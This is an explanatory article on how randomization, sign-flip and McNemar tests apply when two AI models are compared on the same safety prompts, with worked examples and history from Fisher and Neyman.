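# What a randomization test tests when two AI models are compared on the same safety prompts

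## Comparing two models on one set of safety prompts

A randomization test is a way to judge whether a difference between two sets of results could be due to chance. The analyst shuffles the labels on the data many times and recomputes the difference after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the real one. The method doesn't require normally distributed data or a large sample, but it does require a reason to think that the labels could have been assigned differently.

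Researchers who compare AI models like the test because their data come in pairs, with two models answering the same prompts. Many of the prompts are written to draw out harmful answers, and a human or another model marks every answer. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, put 1,200 requests from AILuminate, a public safety benchmark, to a range of models. They counted 30 unsafe answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 39 from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 52 from Claude Sonnet 5. Developers make similar comparisons when they describe a new model. Anthropic, for example, reported fewer failed and borderline responses from Opus 5 than from Opus 4.8 on a set of election-integrity conversations. Does a gap of nine unsafe answers in 1,200, like the one between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, reflect a difference between the models, or could it have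 arisen by chance?

### Scores and differences

Models A and B both answer the same fixed list of *n* prompts, called the **prompt set**. A **run** is one response from one model to one prompt, with its score. The simplest score is 1 if the response violates the safety policy and 0 otherwise. Some evaluators use finer scales. For example, *BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026) scores answers to 480 biomedical prompts from 0 for a refusal to 3 for a complete, workable procedure.

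A randomization test takes the scores as given, so it can't correct a bad scoring rule. Latif and colleagues counted empty and blocked responses as safe, including 211 of GPT-5.5's 1,200. GPT-5.5's unsafe rate was 2.5% across all 1,200 responses, but 3.0% across those their judge model read.

Write $a_i$ for A's score on prompt *i* and $b_i$ for B's. The difference on that prompt, and the average difference over the prompt set, are

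$$d_i = a_i - b_i, \qquad \bar d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i .$$

With 0/1 scores, $d_i$ is +1 where only A fails, −1 where only B fails, and 0 where the models agree. A prompt is **discordant** when one model passes and the other fails.

Each $d_i$ is noisy because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, even with random sampling switched off. Latif and colleagues ran one version of the open model OLMo 3 twice at the same deterministic setting, and only 55% of its AILuminate responses were byte-for-byte identical. The unsafe rate was 4.8% in one run and 5.4% in the other. A model's expected score on a prompt is its average score over infinitely many runs. The **prompt effect** $\tau_i$, which the evaluator wants to know but cannot observe directly, is A's expected score on prompt *i* minus B's.

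Here is an invented example, small enough to check by hand. Models A and B each answer 200 prompts once.

| | B violates | B does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A violates** | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| **A does not** | 6 | 164 | 170 |
| **Total** | 18 | 182 | 200 |

A fails on 30 prompts (15%) and B on 18 (9%). The average difference is (18 − 6)/200 = 0.06, or six percentage points in B's favour.

### Flipping the signs

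A statistical test starts from a **null hypothesis**, a statement (usually of no difference) that the analyst assumes for the sake of argument. The analyst then picks a **test statistic**, a single number that grows as the data depart from what would be expected under the null hypothesis. Here it is the absolute value of the average difference, $|\bar d|$, because a difference in either direction counts. The **p-value** is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a test statistic at least as large as the one observed. People often misread it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. The **false-rejection rate** is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true. If the analyst rejects whenever p is 0.05 or less, a valid test keeps that rate at or below 5%.

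All of this needs a way to find out what the test statistic does when the null hypothesis is true. The **sign-flip test** gets it from the data. Suppose that the labels A and B are interchangeable on every prompt, so that swapping the two models' scores on any of them would have given an equally likely set of results. Swapping the scores on prompt *i* turns $d_i$ into $-d_i$. The procedure is then:

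1. Compute the observed average difference. In the example it is 0.06.
2. Toss a fair coin for every prompt. On heads leave $d_i$ alone, and on tails reverse its sign.
3. Average the 200 new differences.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say R = 10,000, with fresh coins each time.
5. Count the repetitions whose average is at least 0.06 in size, in either direction, and compute

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{count}}{R + 1}.$$

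In the example roughly 227 of the 10,000 repetitions will reach 0.06, give or take about 15, so p comes out near 0.023.

The added 1 counts the real labelling, which is one of the arrangements the coins could have produced. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which uses 10,000 draws throughout, explains that without the added 1, a difference that no shuffle matched would get a p-value of exactly zero, "a value no finite resampling procedure can license". Adding 1 makes the smallest possible p-value from 10,000 draws about 0.0001.

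When there are few signs to flip, the test can check every arrangement instead of drawing some at random. *FDE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that configure software environments, flips signs for 14 whole groups of tasks, which allows $2^{14}$ = 16,384 arrangements. When it compares Gemini-3.6-Flash with Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, 24 of those arrangements give a gap at least as big as the real one, so the p-value is 24/16,384, or about 0.0015.

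*Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) credits the statistician Ronald Fisher with introducing this procedure in 1935. *Measuring the Arrow of Time* (2026) explains why it works. If the null hypothesis is true, the real data set is just one of the relabelled data sets, and its test statistic is as likely as any other to be the largest. The chance that it lands among the top 5% is therefore at most 5%. This holds for any number of prompts and any distribution of scores. The same paper adds that the null hypothesis must include the symmetry that the shuffling uses. Otherwise the guarantee no longer holds, even if the shuffling is properly random.

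The five steps also work with scores other than 0 and 1. Suppose harm is graded from 0 to 3 on five prompts, and the differences between the models are 3, 1, 1, −1 and 0. They sum to 4. Flipping the sign of the zero doesn't change the sum, so there are 16 arrangements of the other four signs to consider. Eight of them give a sum of at least 4 in absolute value, so p is 0.5. An analyst who counted only which model did worse on each prompt would find three prompts in one direction and one in the other, and would get 10/16, or about 0.63. The difference of 3 carries more weight in the first calculation because the test statistic is an average.

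### With 0/1 scores only the discordant prompts matter

In the 200-prompt example, both models fail on 12 prompts and neither fails on 164, so 176 of the differences are zero. Swapping the models' labels on those prompts doesn't change the result. The result of each relabelling therefore depends only on the coin tosses for the 24 discordant prompts, where exactly one model fails.

Let K be the number of discordant prompts that count against A after the flips. The relabelled average difference is then K minus (24 − K), divided by 200, which is (2K − 24)/200. It reaches 0.06 in size exactly when K is at least 18 or at most 6. Since K is the number of heads in 24 fair tosses, the p-value needs no simulation:

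$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{6}\binom{24}{k}\frac{1}{2^{24}} = \frac{2 \times 190{,}051}{16{,}777{,}216} \approx 0.023 .$$

This is the exact **McNemar test**, named after Quinn McNemar's 1947 paper on correlated proportions. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) describes the same procedure, which sets aside the pairs that agree, treats the rest as fair coin tosses, and doubles the probability of the smaller tail. For 0/1 scores, it is the sign-flip test with every arrangement counted instead of a random sample of them. *SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) uses the test in this form to compare a model with a version of itself that needs fewer computing resources, on 472 harmful requests. It counts the responses that changed from safe to harmful and those that changed from harmful to safe, and tests only these.

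The p-value from this test does not measure how large the gap in failure rates is. If we add 1,800 prompts that both models handle safely, the failure rates in the example fall to 1.5% and 0.9%, and the gap shrinks from 6 percentage points to 0.6. The p-value stays the same because the split is still 18 to 6.

The p-value depends on which prompts each model failed, not only on how many. Claude Opus 4.8 gave 39 unsafe answers and GPT-5.5 gave 30. If Opus 4.8 also failed every prompt that GPT-5.5 failed, there would be 9 discordant prompts, all failed by Opus 4.8 alone, and p would be 0.004. If the two models never failed on the same prompt, there would be 69 discordant prompts, split 39 to 30, and p would be about 0.34. The published rates would be the same in both cases, so a reader who has only the two percentages cannot run the paired test. This is a good argument for publishing scores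 prompt by prompt.

The example is also close to the 5% threshold. With 24 discordant prompts, a split of 18 to 6 gives a p-value of 0.023 and a split of 17 to 7 gives 0.064, and no split gives a value in between. An analyst who rejects at 5% therefore needs a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6, and will reject a true null hypothesis only 2.3% of the time. A test is **conservative** if it rejects a true null hypothesis less often than its stated rate, and **liberal** if it does so more often. Fagerland and colleagues examined 9,595 scenarios at a stated rate of 5% and found that the exact McNemar test rejected a true null hypothesis 2.0% of the time on average, and never more than 3.7%.

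They consider this bad enough to advise against using the exact version at all. They recommend the mid-p version instead, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided p-value and would bring the example down to 0.015. The mid-p version doesn't guarantee a false positive rate of at most 5%, though its rate never exceeded 5% in any of their scenarios. The exact version is more useful here because its guarantee follows directly from the coin tosses, which makes it easier to see what the guarantee depends on.

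### How evaluators state the null hypothesis

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library that does this arithmetic. It takes a table with one row per item, model and score, and returns a publication-ready line with the difference, a 95% confidence interval, the p-value and the number of items. It can read the output of two widely used evaluation programs, lm-evaluation-harness and HELM. Its sign-flip test goes through every arrangement for up to 12 items and samples arrangements at random for larger sets. Its McNemar test is exact below 25 discordant pairs and uses a large-sample approximation for 25 or more, so the example, with 24, gets the exact calculation.

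Chandrahas states the null hypothesis of the sign-flip test as "the two models are exchangeable on that item", which matches what the coin tosses do. But the same paper opens by describing an evaluation result as a noisy estimate of "an underlying population quantity", and the confidence interval that the library prints beside the p-value is for the *average* difference. The library's documentation of its methods does not say that the interval and the p-value are about the same thing, and the coin tosses alone give no reason to think so, though a user who sees them side by side would naturally assume it.

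Other descriptions are less precise. Mitra (2026), in *Spark-LLM-Eval*, a system for running evaluations across many machines, gives the null hypothesis of McNemar's test as "equal performance", which is ambiguous. On one reading, two models with the same failure rate perform equally even if they fail on entirely different prompts. Mitra's software also offers a permutation test that randomly swaps the model labels on each example, which is the procedure above under another name.

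*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), an experiment on AI code editing, presents its sign-flip test as a test of the mean difference in a population of tasks. It assumes that the null hypothesis of a zero mean difference implies that the differences are symmetric around zero. This implication does not hold for graded scores. For example, differences of −1, −1, −1 and +3 average zero but are not symmetric around it.

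So people interpret the same calculation in different ways. In the example it gives 0.023, and at the usual threshold the analyst rejects a hypothesis. That hypothesis might be that A and B do not differ on any of the 200 prompts, that their differences cancel out over those 200, or that their differences cancel out over a much larger population of prompts that the 200 are meant to represent. A developer choosing which model to release would probably care most about the last of these, but the coin tosses involved only the 200 prompts.

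## The hypothesis of no difference on any prompt

The coin tosses are used to test the hypothesis that A and B do not differ on any of the 200 prompts, which statisticians call the **sharp null**. An evaluator can state this hypothesis by treating the scores as either fixed numbers or random draws. The sign-flip calculation is the same either way, but the justification for swapping the labels is different.

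### Fixed scores

Fisher treated outcomes as fixed. One of his examples uses Charles Darwin's measurements of 15 pairs of maize plants, each pair made up of one cross-fertilized and one self-fertilized plant. The sharp null is that each of the 30 plants would have grown exactly as tall under the other treatment. Ding (2014), in *A Paradox From Randomization-Based Causal Inference*, writes it as

$$Y_{ij}(1) = Y_{ij}(0) \quad \text{for every pair } i \text{ and both plants } j = 1, 2,$$

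where $Y_{ij}(1)$ is the height of a plant under cross-fertilization and $Y_{ij}(0)$ its height under self-fertilization. The experimenter only ever sees one of the two. The hypothesis is "sharp" because it fills in the other.

The two plants in a pair can still differ, since seeds and soil differ. In the first pair, the cross-fertilized plant was 6.125 inches taller. If the sharp null is true, swapping the treatments within that pair would have made the difference exactly −6.125. The same holds for every pair, so an analyst can list all $2^{15}$ = 32,768 results the experiment could have had. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) reprints the heights and enumerates the arrangements in a few lines of code. The cross-fertilized plants were 2.6 inches taller on average, and 1,726 of the arrangements give a gap at least that large in either direction, so the p-value is 0.053.

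When two AI models are compared, the two occasions on which the evaluator sends a prompt, here called slots, correspond to the two plants. A slot includes everything apart from the choice of model that could affect the score, such as the state of the server and the random numbers used in sampling. The sharp null is that, in any given slot, A and B would have received the same score. If the two scores on a prompt differ under this hypothesis, the difference comes from the slots, and swapping the models between slots would have swapped their scores. If each model instead had one fixed score on each prompt, a single prompt that A fails and B passes would refute the sharp null, and no test would be needed.

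In this version, all the randomness comes from assigning models to slots, as it came from assigning treatments to plants. Evaluators rarely assign models to slots at random, so the random-draw version is usually more natural for language models.

### Random scores

Here the scores themselves are random. The sharp null is that on every prompt the pair of scores has the same joint distribution after a swap:

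$$(a_i, b_i) \overset{d}{=} (b_i, a_i) \quad \text{for every prompt } i.$$

The symbol in the middle means "has the same distribution as". This property is called **exchangeability**, which means that swapping the labels leaves the joint distribution of the data unchanged.

If the two runs on a prompt are independent, the condition requires only that both models have the same score distribution on that prompt. Let $f_i(x)$ be the probability that A scores *x* on prompt *i*, and $g_i(x)$ the probability that B does. The probability that A scores *x* and B scores *y* is $f_i(x)\,g_i(y)$, and after a swap it is $g_i(x)\,f_i(y)$. Setting the two equal and summing over *y* gives $f_i(x) = g_i(x)$.

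With 0/1 scores, this means that A and B have the same probability of failing each prompt, so every prompt effect is zero. That probability can vary by any amount from prompt to prompt. For example, both models might fail one prompt 90% of the time and another 0.1% of the time.

With graded scores, the sharp null is stricter than a zero average difference on every prompt, because differences can average zero without being symmetric around it. If A always scores 1 on a prompt, while B scores 0 two-thirds of the time and 3 one-third of the time, both average 1. The prompt effect is then zero, but the sharp null is false.

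The sign-flip test requires slightly less than equal distributions, because it uses only the differences. If A always scores 1 and B scores 0 or 2 with equal probability, the models behave differently, but $d_i$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the test cannot distinguish this case from the sharp null.

The random-score version is also old. Hemerik (2023), in *On the term "randomization test"*, describes a 1942 paper by the statistician Jerzy Neyman that assumes only "symmetry of the probability law", without requiring a randomized experiment. George Box and S. L. Andersen similarly argued in 1953 that the test needs a likelihood that stays the same when the observations change places.

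### Why the false-rejection rate is at most 5%

Assume the random-score version, and assume that the results on different prompts are independent. The proof then takes five steps.

1. On each prompt, $d_i$ and $-d_i$ are equally likely. To someone who knows only the size $|d_i|$, the sign is therefore a fair coin toss.
2. Because the prompts are independent, the coin tosses are too. Given all the sizes, each of the $M = 2^n$ arrangements of signs has probability $1/M$, and the real data are one of them.
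3. Give every arrangement the p-value it would have had as the real data. That is the share of the M arrangements whose test statistic is at least as large as its own.
4. Collect the arrangements with a p-value of 0.05 or less, and pick out the one with the smallest test statistic. Everything else in the collection has a statistic at least as large, so its p-value counts the entire collection. That p-value is at most 0.05, so the collection holds at most 5% of the M arrangements.
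5. The real data therefore land in the collection at most 5% of the time.

This is true for any set of sizes, so it is true overall, and it holds for any test statistic. Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2025), in *Randomization Inference*, prove a more general result, which they credit to Wassily Hoeffding in 1952, for any group of transformations that leaves the distribution of the data unchanged when the null hypothesis is true. They call this condition the "randomization hypothesis", and sign changes are their first example of it.

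Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, calls a test valid if its false-rejection rate never exceeds the stated rate, and exact if the two are equal. The sign-flip test is valid. People usually call it exact too, but ties usually keep its rate below 5%. Ritzwoller and colleagues bring the rate to exactly 5% by rejecting at random in borderline cases. In the 200-prompt example, the analyst would always reject at a split of 18 to 6 or worse, and would reject at 17 to 7 with a probability of 0.66. Few people would want a verdict on a model's safety to depend on a random draw, so most accept a rate of at most 5%.

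Step 2 also requires the prompts to be independent. Symmetry on each prompt makes a positive or negative sign equally likely, but all combinations of signs are equally likely only if the prompts are independent too. Suppose that six prompts are successive turns of one conversation, that a model which fails on the first turn also fails on the other five, and that both models are equally likely to fail. The symmetry then holds on every turn. But whenever only one model fails, all six differences have the same sign, so the sign-flip test gives p = 2/64, or 0.031, and rejects a true hypothesis.

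This problem arises when runs share something random, such as the earlier turns of a conversation. Similar wording alone does not cause it. If every run is a fresh draw, two paraphrases of the same request still have independent run-to-run noise, and under the sharp null that noise is the only source of differences between the models.

### All sixteen relabellings of four prompts

Suppose that A and B answer four prompts, with harm graded from 0 to 3.

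| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Difference** | 3 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

The differences sum to 5, and their average is 1.25. The next table lists all 16 relabellings. Each row pairs one relabelling with its mirror image, which swaps the labels on the prompts that the first leaves unchanged.

| Swapped | Differences | Sum | Swapped | Differences | Sum |
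|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3, 2, 1, −1 | **5** | 1, 2, 3, 4 | −3, −2, −1, 1 | **−5** |
| 4 | 3, 2, 1, 1 | **7** | 1, 2, 3 | −3, −2, −1, −1 | **−7** |
| 3, 4 | 3, 2, −1, 1 | **5** | 1, 2 | −3, −2, 1, −1 | **−5** |
| 3 | 3, 2, −1, −1 | 3 | 1, 2, 4 | −3, −2, 1, 1 | −3 |
| 2, 4 | 3, −2, 1, 1 | 3 | 1, 3 | −3, 2, −1, −1 | −3 |
| 2 | 3, −2, 1, −1 | 1 | 1, 3, 4 | −3, 2, −1, 1 | −1 |
| 1, 4 | −3, 2, 1, 1 | 1 | 2, 3 | 3, −2, −1, −1 | −1 |
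| 1 | −3, 2, 1, −1 | −1 | 2, 3, 4 | 3, −2, −1, 1 | 1 |

Six of the 16 sums, shown in bold, have an absolute value of at least 5, so the p-value is 6/16, or 0.375. If the sharp null is true, each of the 16 sums was equally likely to be the real result. Two of them would have given a p-value of 0.125, four would have given 0.375, four 0.625 and six 1. The chance of a p-value of 0.375 or less is therefore (2 + 4)/16, or 0.375, as the proof requires.

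No result on four prompts could reject the sharp null at 5%, because the smallest possible p-value is 2/16. Rejection requires at least six prompts with a nonzero difference, and with only six, all the differences must have the same sign.

### Why equality on average is not enough

The test generates data sets that could have occurred, so the analyst needs a hypothesis that determines what those data sets are. A hypothesis about averages is not specific enough to determine them.

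Suppose two models each fail half the time on average across two prompts. In one scenario, both models fail each prompt half the time. The average difference between them is then 0 in 37.5% of evaluations, ±0.5 in 50%, and ±1 in 12.5%. In another scenario, A always fails prompt 1 and never fails prompt 2, while B does the opposite, so the average difference is always 0. The prompt effects average zero in both scenarios, so an analyst who assumes only a zero average cannot know how often a gap of 0.5 would occur by chance.

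The sign flips also produce an impossible result in the scenario where each model always fails a different prompt. The real differences are +1 and −1. Flipping the first gives −1 and −1, which would mean that A passed a prompt it always fails. The test counts this result as one of four equally likely ones.

Lang (2015), in *A Closer Look at Testing the "No-Treatment-Effect" Hypothesis in a Comparative Experiment*, makes the same point about randomized experiments. Under the sharp null, the observed outcomes determine all the unobserved ones, so the analyst can compute the distribution of the test statistic. Under the average null, that distribution still depends on the unobserved outcomes. Neyman's solution was to divide the estimated difference by its estimated standard error and compare the result with a normal distribution. This gives an approximate test of the average null, without the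 guarantee that the sharp null provides.

### Fisher, Neyman and Welch

Neyman cared about averages because he was thinking about agricultural experiments. In a paper he presented to the Royal Statistical Society in 1935, his null hypothesis was that the treatments have the same mean yield over the whole field. He thought it immaterial whether two varieties "react a little differently to the local differences in the soil". Fisher replied angrily. He conceded that Neyman's question might be more important, but said it was not the one he himself had set out to answer.

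Sabbaghi and Rubin (2014), in *Comments on the Neyman-Fisher Controversy and Its Consequences*, reworked Neyman's calculations and found an algebraic mistake. His claim that one of the standard designs was biased towards finding differences does not hold in general, but his distinction between the two hypotheses still stands. In 1937 the statistician B. L. Welch pointed out that Neyman was not testing Fisher's hypothesis. Fisher never wrote the sharp null in the notation used above, but Lang names Welch among those who concluded that Fisher's randomization test relies on it. Donald Rubin introduced the name "sharp null" in 1980.

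If a treatment has the same effect on every unit, the hypothesis of no effect on any unit is equivalent to the hypothesis of zero average effect, because a constant effect averages zero only if it is zero everywhere. A constant effect is hard to believe for safety prompts, since two models that both refuse nearly every crude request for a weapon can still differ a great deal on subtler requests.

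Lang compares the standard tests on data from an experiment with 64 students in a driving simulator, 32 of them using a cell phone. The phone users took 52 milliseconds longer to react on average.

| Test | Hypothesis of no effect | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher randomization test | Each of the 64 students would react equally fast with or without a phone | 0.0074 |
| Neyman randomization test | The average over these 64 students would be the same with or without a phone | 0.0075 |
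| Permutation test | Reaction times have the same distribution with and without a phone | 0.0074 |
| Wilcoxon rank-sum test | The same, for continuous distributions | 0.0184 |
| Welch's t-test | Expected reaction times are equal | 0.0110 |

The Fisher and Neyman p-values are nearly identical, but they support different conclusions. Rejecting Fisher's hypothesis means that the phone affected at least one of the 64 students, while rejecting Neyman's means that it changed their average reaction time. The Fisher and permutation p-values agree because both tests use the same arithmetic, though Fisher's test treats the reaction times as fixed and the permutation test treats them as random. Lang calls these two p-values identical "numerically (not conceptually!)". Likewise, the fixed-score and random-score versions of the sign-flip test use the same arithmetic but differ in whether they treat the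 scores as random.

The sharp null implies the average null, but Ding shows that Neyman's test can reject the average null on data where Fisher's test does not reject the sharp null. In one set of 86 matched pairs, 24 were discordant and split 16 to 8. Neyman's test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.049, and Fisher's gives 0.076. Ding attributes such reversals to the variance. Fisher's test, which flips signs, measures spread around zero, while Neyman's measures it around the observed average, which makes it smaller whenever that average is not zero. In this example, though, most of the disagreement comes from Neyman's use of a normal approximation. With the same approximation, Fisher's test gives 0.051.

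### The null and the statistic

The sign-flip test has the same null hypothesis whichever test statistic the analyst chooses. The statistic is usually the average difference, but the null hypothesis is not about the average. Branson and Bind (2017), in *Randomization-based Inference for Bernoulli-Trial Experiments and Implications for Observational Studies*, describe the randomization test of the sharp null as a procedure in which the analyst specifies how the labels could have been assigned, chooses a statistic and computes the p-value. The difference in means is one common choice of statistic.

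In the four-prompt example, using the average difference gives a p of 0.375. Counting only which model did worse on each prompt gives 0.625, as it did for the earlier 3-to-1 split. An analyst worried only about the most dangerous answers might compare how many scores of 3 each model received. The data contain only one 3, so the gap is 1 under every relabelling and p is 1. All three tests have the same sharp null, but they can detect different kinds of difference. Each is valid provided that the analyst chose the statistic before seeing the results, a condition that Sabbaghi and Rubin also attach.

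For pass/fail scores, Ding proves that every statistic is equivalent to the difference in means. This result applies to safety work only if the statistic treats all prompts alike. An evaluator who gives double weight to prompts about biological weapons will generally get a different p-value, even with the same passes and failures.

In the 200-prompt example, the p-value of 0.023 is evidence against the hypothesis that A and B have the same probability of failing on each prompt. If that hypothesis is false, the probabilities differ on at least one prompt. The test does not identify where they differ, and the hypothesis could be false because of prompts on which B is more likely to fail than A.

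A high p-value is also weak evidence that the models behave alike. Suppose the 24 discordant prompts had split 12 to 12, and in repeated runs A always failed the same 12 and B always failed the other 12. The sharp null would be false, but the average difference would be zero, every relabelling would match or exceed it, and the p-value would be 1.

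## What takes the place of random assignment

In a drug trial that assigns patients by coin toss, each patient takes either the drug or the placebo, and the sharp null specifies the unseen outcome the patient would have had on the other treatment. The probabilities in the test come from the coin toss, because every other assignment was as likely as the one that happened.

When two models answer the same 200 prompts, the evaluator has both models' answers to every prompt, so no outcome is missing. The sign-flip test swaps the labels A and B as if they had been randomly assigned, although nothing was. The random swaps in its 10,000 repetitions can't justify this, because the analyst makes them after the answers are in, only to do the calculation. Treating the labels as interchangeable therefore needs another justification.

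### Random assignment or assumed symmetry

Hemerik and Goeman (2019), in *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea*, contrast two of Fisher's examples. In one, a lady who says she can taste whether the milk went in first gets eight cups of tea in random order, four with milk first and four with tea first. There are 70 possible orders, so if she can't tell the difference, her chance of picking out all four milk-first cups is 1/70, or 1.4%. Because the experimenter chose the order at random, this chance is the same however she guesses, even if she always favors one pattern, so the test requires no assumptions about her.

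Fisher's other example compares the heights of 100 Englishmen and 100 Frenchmen. The analyst shuffles the 200 measurements between the two groups, although nationality was not randomly assigned. This is valid only if the men are random samples from their two populations, which makes the 200 heights exchangeable when the populations have the same distribution.

Hemerik and Goeman call the tea experiment a randomization test and the height comparison a permutation test. They follow several earlier writers, including Patrick Onghena, who proposed keeping the two terms strictly apart. In an earlier textbook, published in 2007, Onghena and Eugene Edgington had described randomization tests as a subclass of permutation tests. Hemerik and Goeman count flipping signs as a randomization test if the experimenter randomized the treatments within each pair, which doesn't happen in an ordinary comparison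 of two AI models.

The justification also determines which relabellings the analyst may use. After a random assignment, these are the assignments the experimenter could have drawn. Without one, the proof requires the relabellings to form a **group**, which means that the list includes leaving the data unchanged, that for every relabelling the list includes one that undoes it, and that doing any two in succession is equivalent to one on the list. The full set of sign flips meets these conditions.

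Restricting the relabellings to a tidier set can make the test reject a true hypothesis far too often. Suppose two equally safe models disagree on all six prompts of a small test, and the analyst compares the real labelling only with the 20 relabellings that swap exactly three prompts. A split of 6 to 0 or 5 to 1 produces a larger gap than all 20, so p is 1/21, or 0.048. But six fair coin flips split that unevenly in 14 of 64 cases, so an analyst testing at the 5% level rejects a true hypothesis 22% of the time. Hemerik and Goeman cite published studies that used "balanced permutations", a similar restriction with the same flaw.

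### The hospital wards

Zhang and Zhao (2023), in *What is a randomization test?*, call a test a randomization test only if it has **physical randomization**, meaning chance that the experimenter deliberately introduces. They call any test without it a **quasi-randomization test**, however the analyst computes it. They imagine two studies of paired units. In the first, chance decides which unit in each pair gets which treatment. In the second, the analyst pairs units that have already had different treatments. Swapping labels within pairs gives the same p-value in both studies, but in the second it relies on the paired units being alike in everything except the treatment, and somebody may later discover a difference that nobody had thought of.

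Zhang and Zhao's real example is a trial at a hospital in Melbourne, which withdrew weekend services by allied health staff, such as physiotherapists, from six wards. All six wards had the services in the first month, and one more ward lost them each month for the next six months, in an order that the researchers had randomized. The trial tested whether patients stayed longer without the services. Zhang and Zhao ran seven randomization tests on the data. One permuted only the order of the wards, which has 720 possibilities. The other six permuted the patients' months of admission or their wards, either as well as the order or instead of it. The table gives one-sided p-values for four of the seven tests.

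| What the test permutes | No adjustment | Adjusted for ward | Adjusted for ward and month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of withdrawal (randomized) | 0.083 | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| Order of withdrawal and month | 0.003 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 |
| Month | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 |
| Ward | <0.0001 | 0.005 | <0.0001 |

Without adjustment, the randomization test gives a p-value of 0.083, while the six quasi-randomization tests give p-values from 0.003 to below 0.0001. Those six tests treat patients as interchangeable across wards or months, but the patients were not, because the wards had different specialties and stays were getting longer throughout the trial.

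The trial does contain evidence of an effect, since the randomization test also rejects the null hypothesis when the statistic adjusts for ward. But the quasi-randomization tests were much more sensitive to the choice of statistic. When Zhang and Zhao permuted the wards, the 90% confidence interval for the effect on the logarithm of the length of stay was 0.30 to 0.42 without adjustment and 0.04 to 0.19 after adjusting for ward, so the two intervals did not overlap.

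Month and ward have counterparts in a model comparison, such as the day of the run and the provider. If an evaluator runs A on Monday through one provider and B on Friday through another with its own content filter, a low p-value is evidence that something differs between the two sets of scores. That could be the models, the day, the provider or the filter. As Zhang and Zhao point out, a test of this kind checks its background assumptions along with its null hypothesis, and an experimenter can take those assumptions as given because of physical randomization.

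### The wider use of the name

Many statisticians use "randomization test" for any test based on this kind of symmetry, even if nothing was randomized. Ritzwoller and colleagues do so, while acknowledging that the literature uses the term ambiguously. Their example of sign changes is a survey of households before and after a policy change, with no random assignment. They assume that the households' changes are symmetric around zero under the null hypothesis.

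Ramdas, Barber and colleagues (2022), in *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions*, make exchangeability the null hypothesis, so it does not need separate justification. This weakens the conclusion, because rejecting the null shows only that the two sets of scores are not exchangeable, which a different content filter alone can cause.

Statisticians have also disagreed about when shuffling is appropriate. Lock Morgan (2017) recounts in *Reallocating and Resampling* that Fisher applied it to both randomized experiments and random samples, while John Tukey accepted it only for experiments. Lock Morgan's calculations favour Fisher's view. For a two-group test of the sharp null, shuffling did better in small samples than drawing new samples from the data, whether the data came from a randomized experiment or a random sample. But both settings involve random assignment or random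 sampling, and a comparison on a fixed list of prompts may involve neither.

### Where the chance could come from

The best candidate to replace random assignment is the sampling of responses. A language model usually picks each word at random from a set of likely ones, and two models do this independently. The random-score version of the sharp null relies on this randomness, which justifies a test of the sharp null on the prompts in the set, under the conditions in which the models ran, but not any claim about other prompts. In Zhang and Zhao's terms, the test is still a quasi-randomization test, because the randomness is in the outcomes rather than the assignment, and the evaluator has to assume that the conditions were equal.

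The **choice of prompts** can supply the randomness even if each model always gives the same answer to a given prompt. Suppose an evaluator draws 200 prompts at random from a bank of 10,000. The differences between the models are then practically independent draws from one distribution, and the test can validly flip their signs if that distribution is symmetric around zero. For pass/fail scores, this means that A and B fail equally often across the bank. This argument holds only if the prompts are drawn at random. People usually write or select the safety prompts in a benchmark, and it is hard to say what population those prompts would be a random sample of.

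The **grader** may be random too, since a model that marks answers can give the same answer different marks on different runs. If nothing else varies, the null hypothesis is that, for these 400 particular answers, the grader is as likely to fail A's answer as B's on each prompt. This narrow hypothesis could be false even for two equally harmful answers, if the grader favours one model's style.

A developer who wants to compare two training methods rather than two finished models has to account for the **training run**, because the same method produces a slightly different model each time. With one model per method, chance in a training run affects all 200 answers at once, so the only justified swap is to exchange every label together. That swap changes the sign of the average difference but not its size, so the two-sided p-value is always 1, however many prompts are used. With four models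 per method, there are 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups, as with the teacups, and the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/70, or 0.029.

### When nothing is random

Suppose that both models and the grader always return the same result for the same input, and that a regulator has fixed the list of 200 prompts, so the comparison is only about those prompts. Few real systems are this consistent, as the repeated runs of OLMo 3 showed, but the case shows what the p-value depends on.

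The gap of six percentage points between A and B is then a fact about the two models and this list of prompts, and a second evaluation would reproduce it exactly. The sharp null is also false, since any one of the 24 discordant prompts is enough to disprove it. The test still returns a p-value of 0.023, but this can't be evidence against a hypothesis the evaluator already knows is false, and a p-value of 0.5 would not have made the hypothesis more believable. There is also no false-rejection rate to control, since the evaluation can only have one result.

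Freedman and Lane (1983), in *A Nonstochastic Interpretation of Reported Significance Levels*, proposed a way to interpret p-values for data that involve no chance. Their technical report, *Significance Testing in a Nonstochastic Setting*, applies it to graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. One large department accepted 54 of 191 men (28%) and 94 of 393 women (24%) for the academic year 1973–74. A standard test gives a p-value of 0.26. But the data cover every applicant, so there was no random sample, and sex was not randomly assigned.

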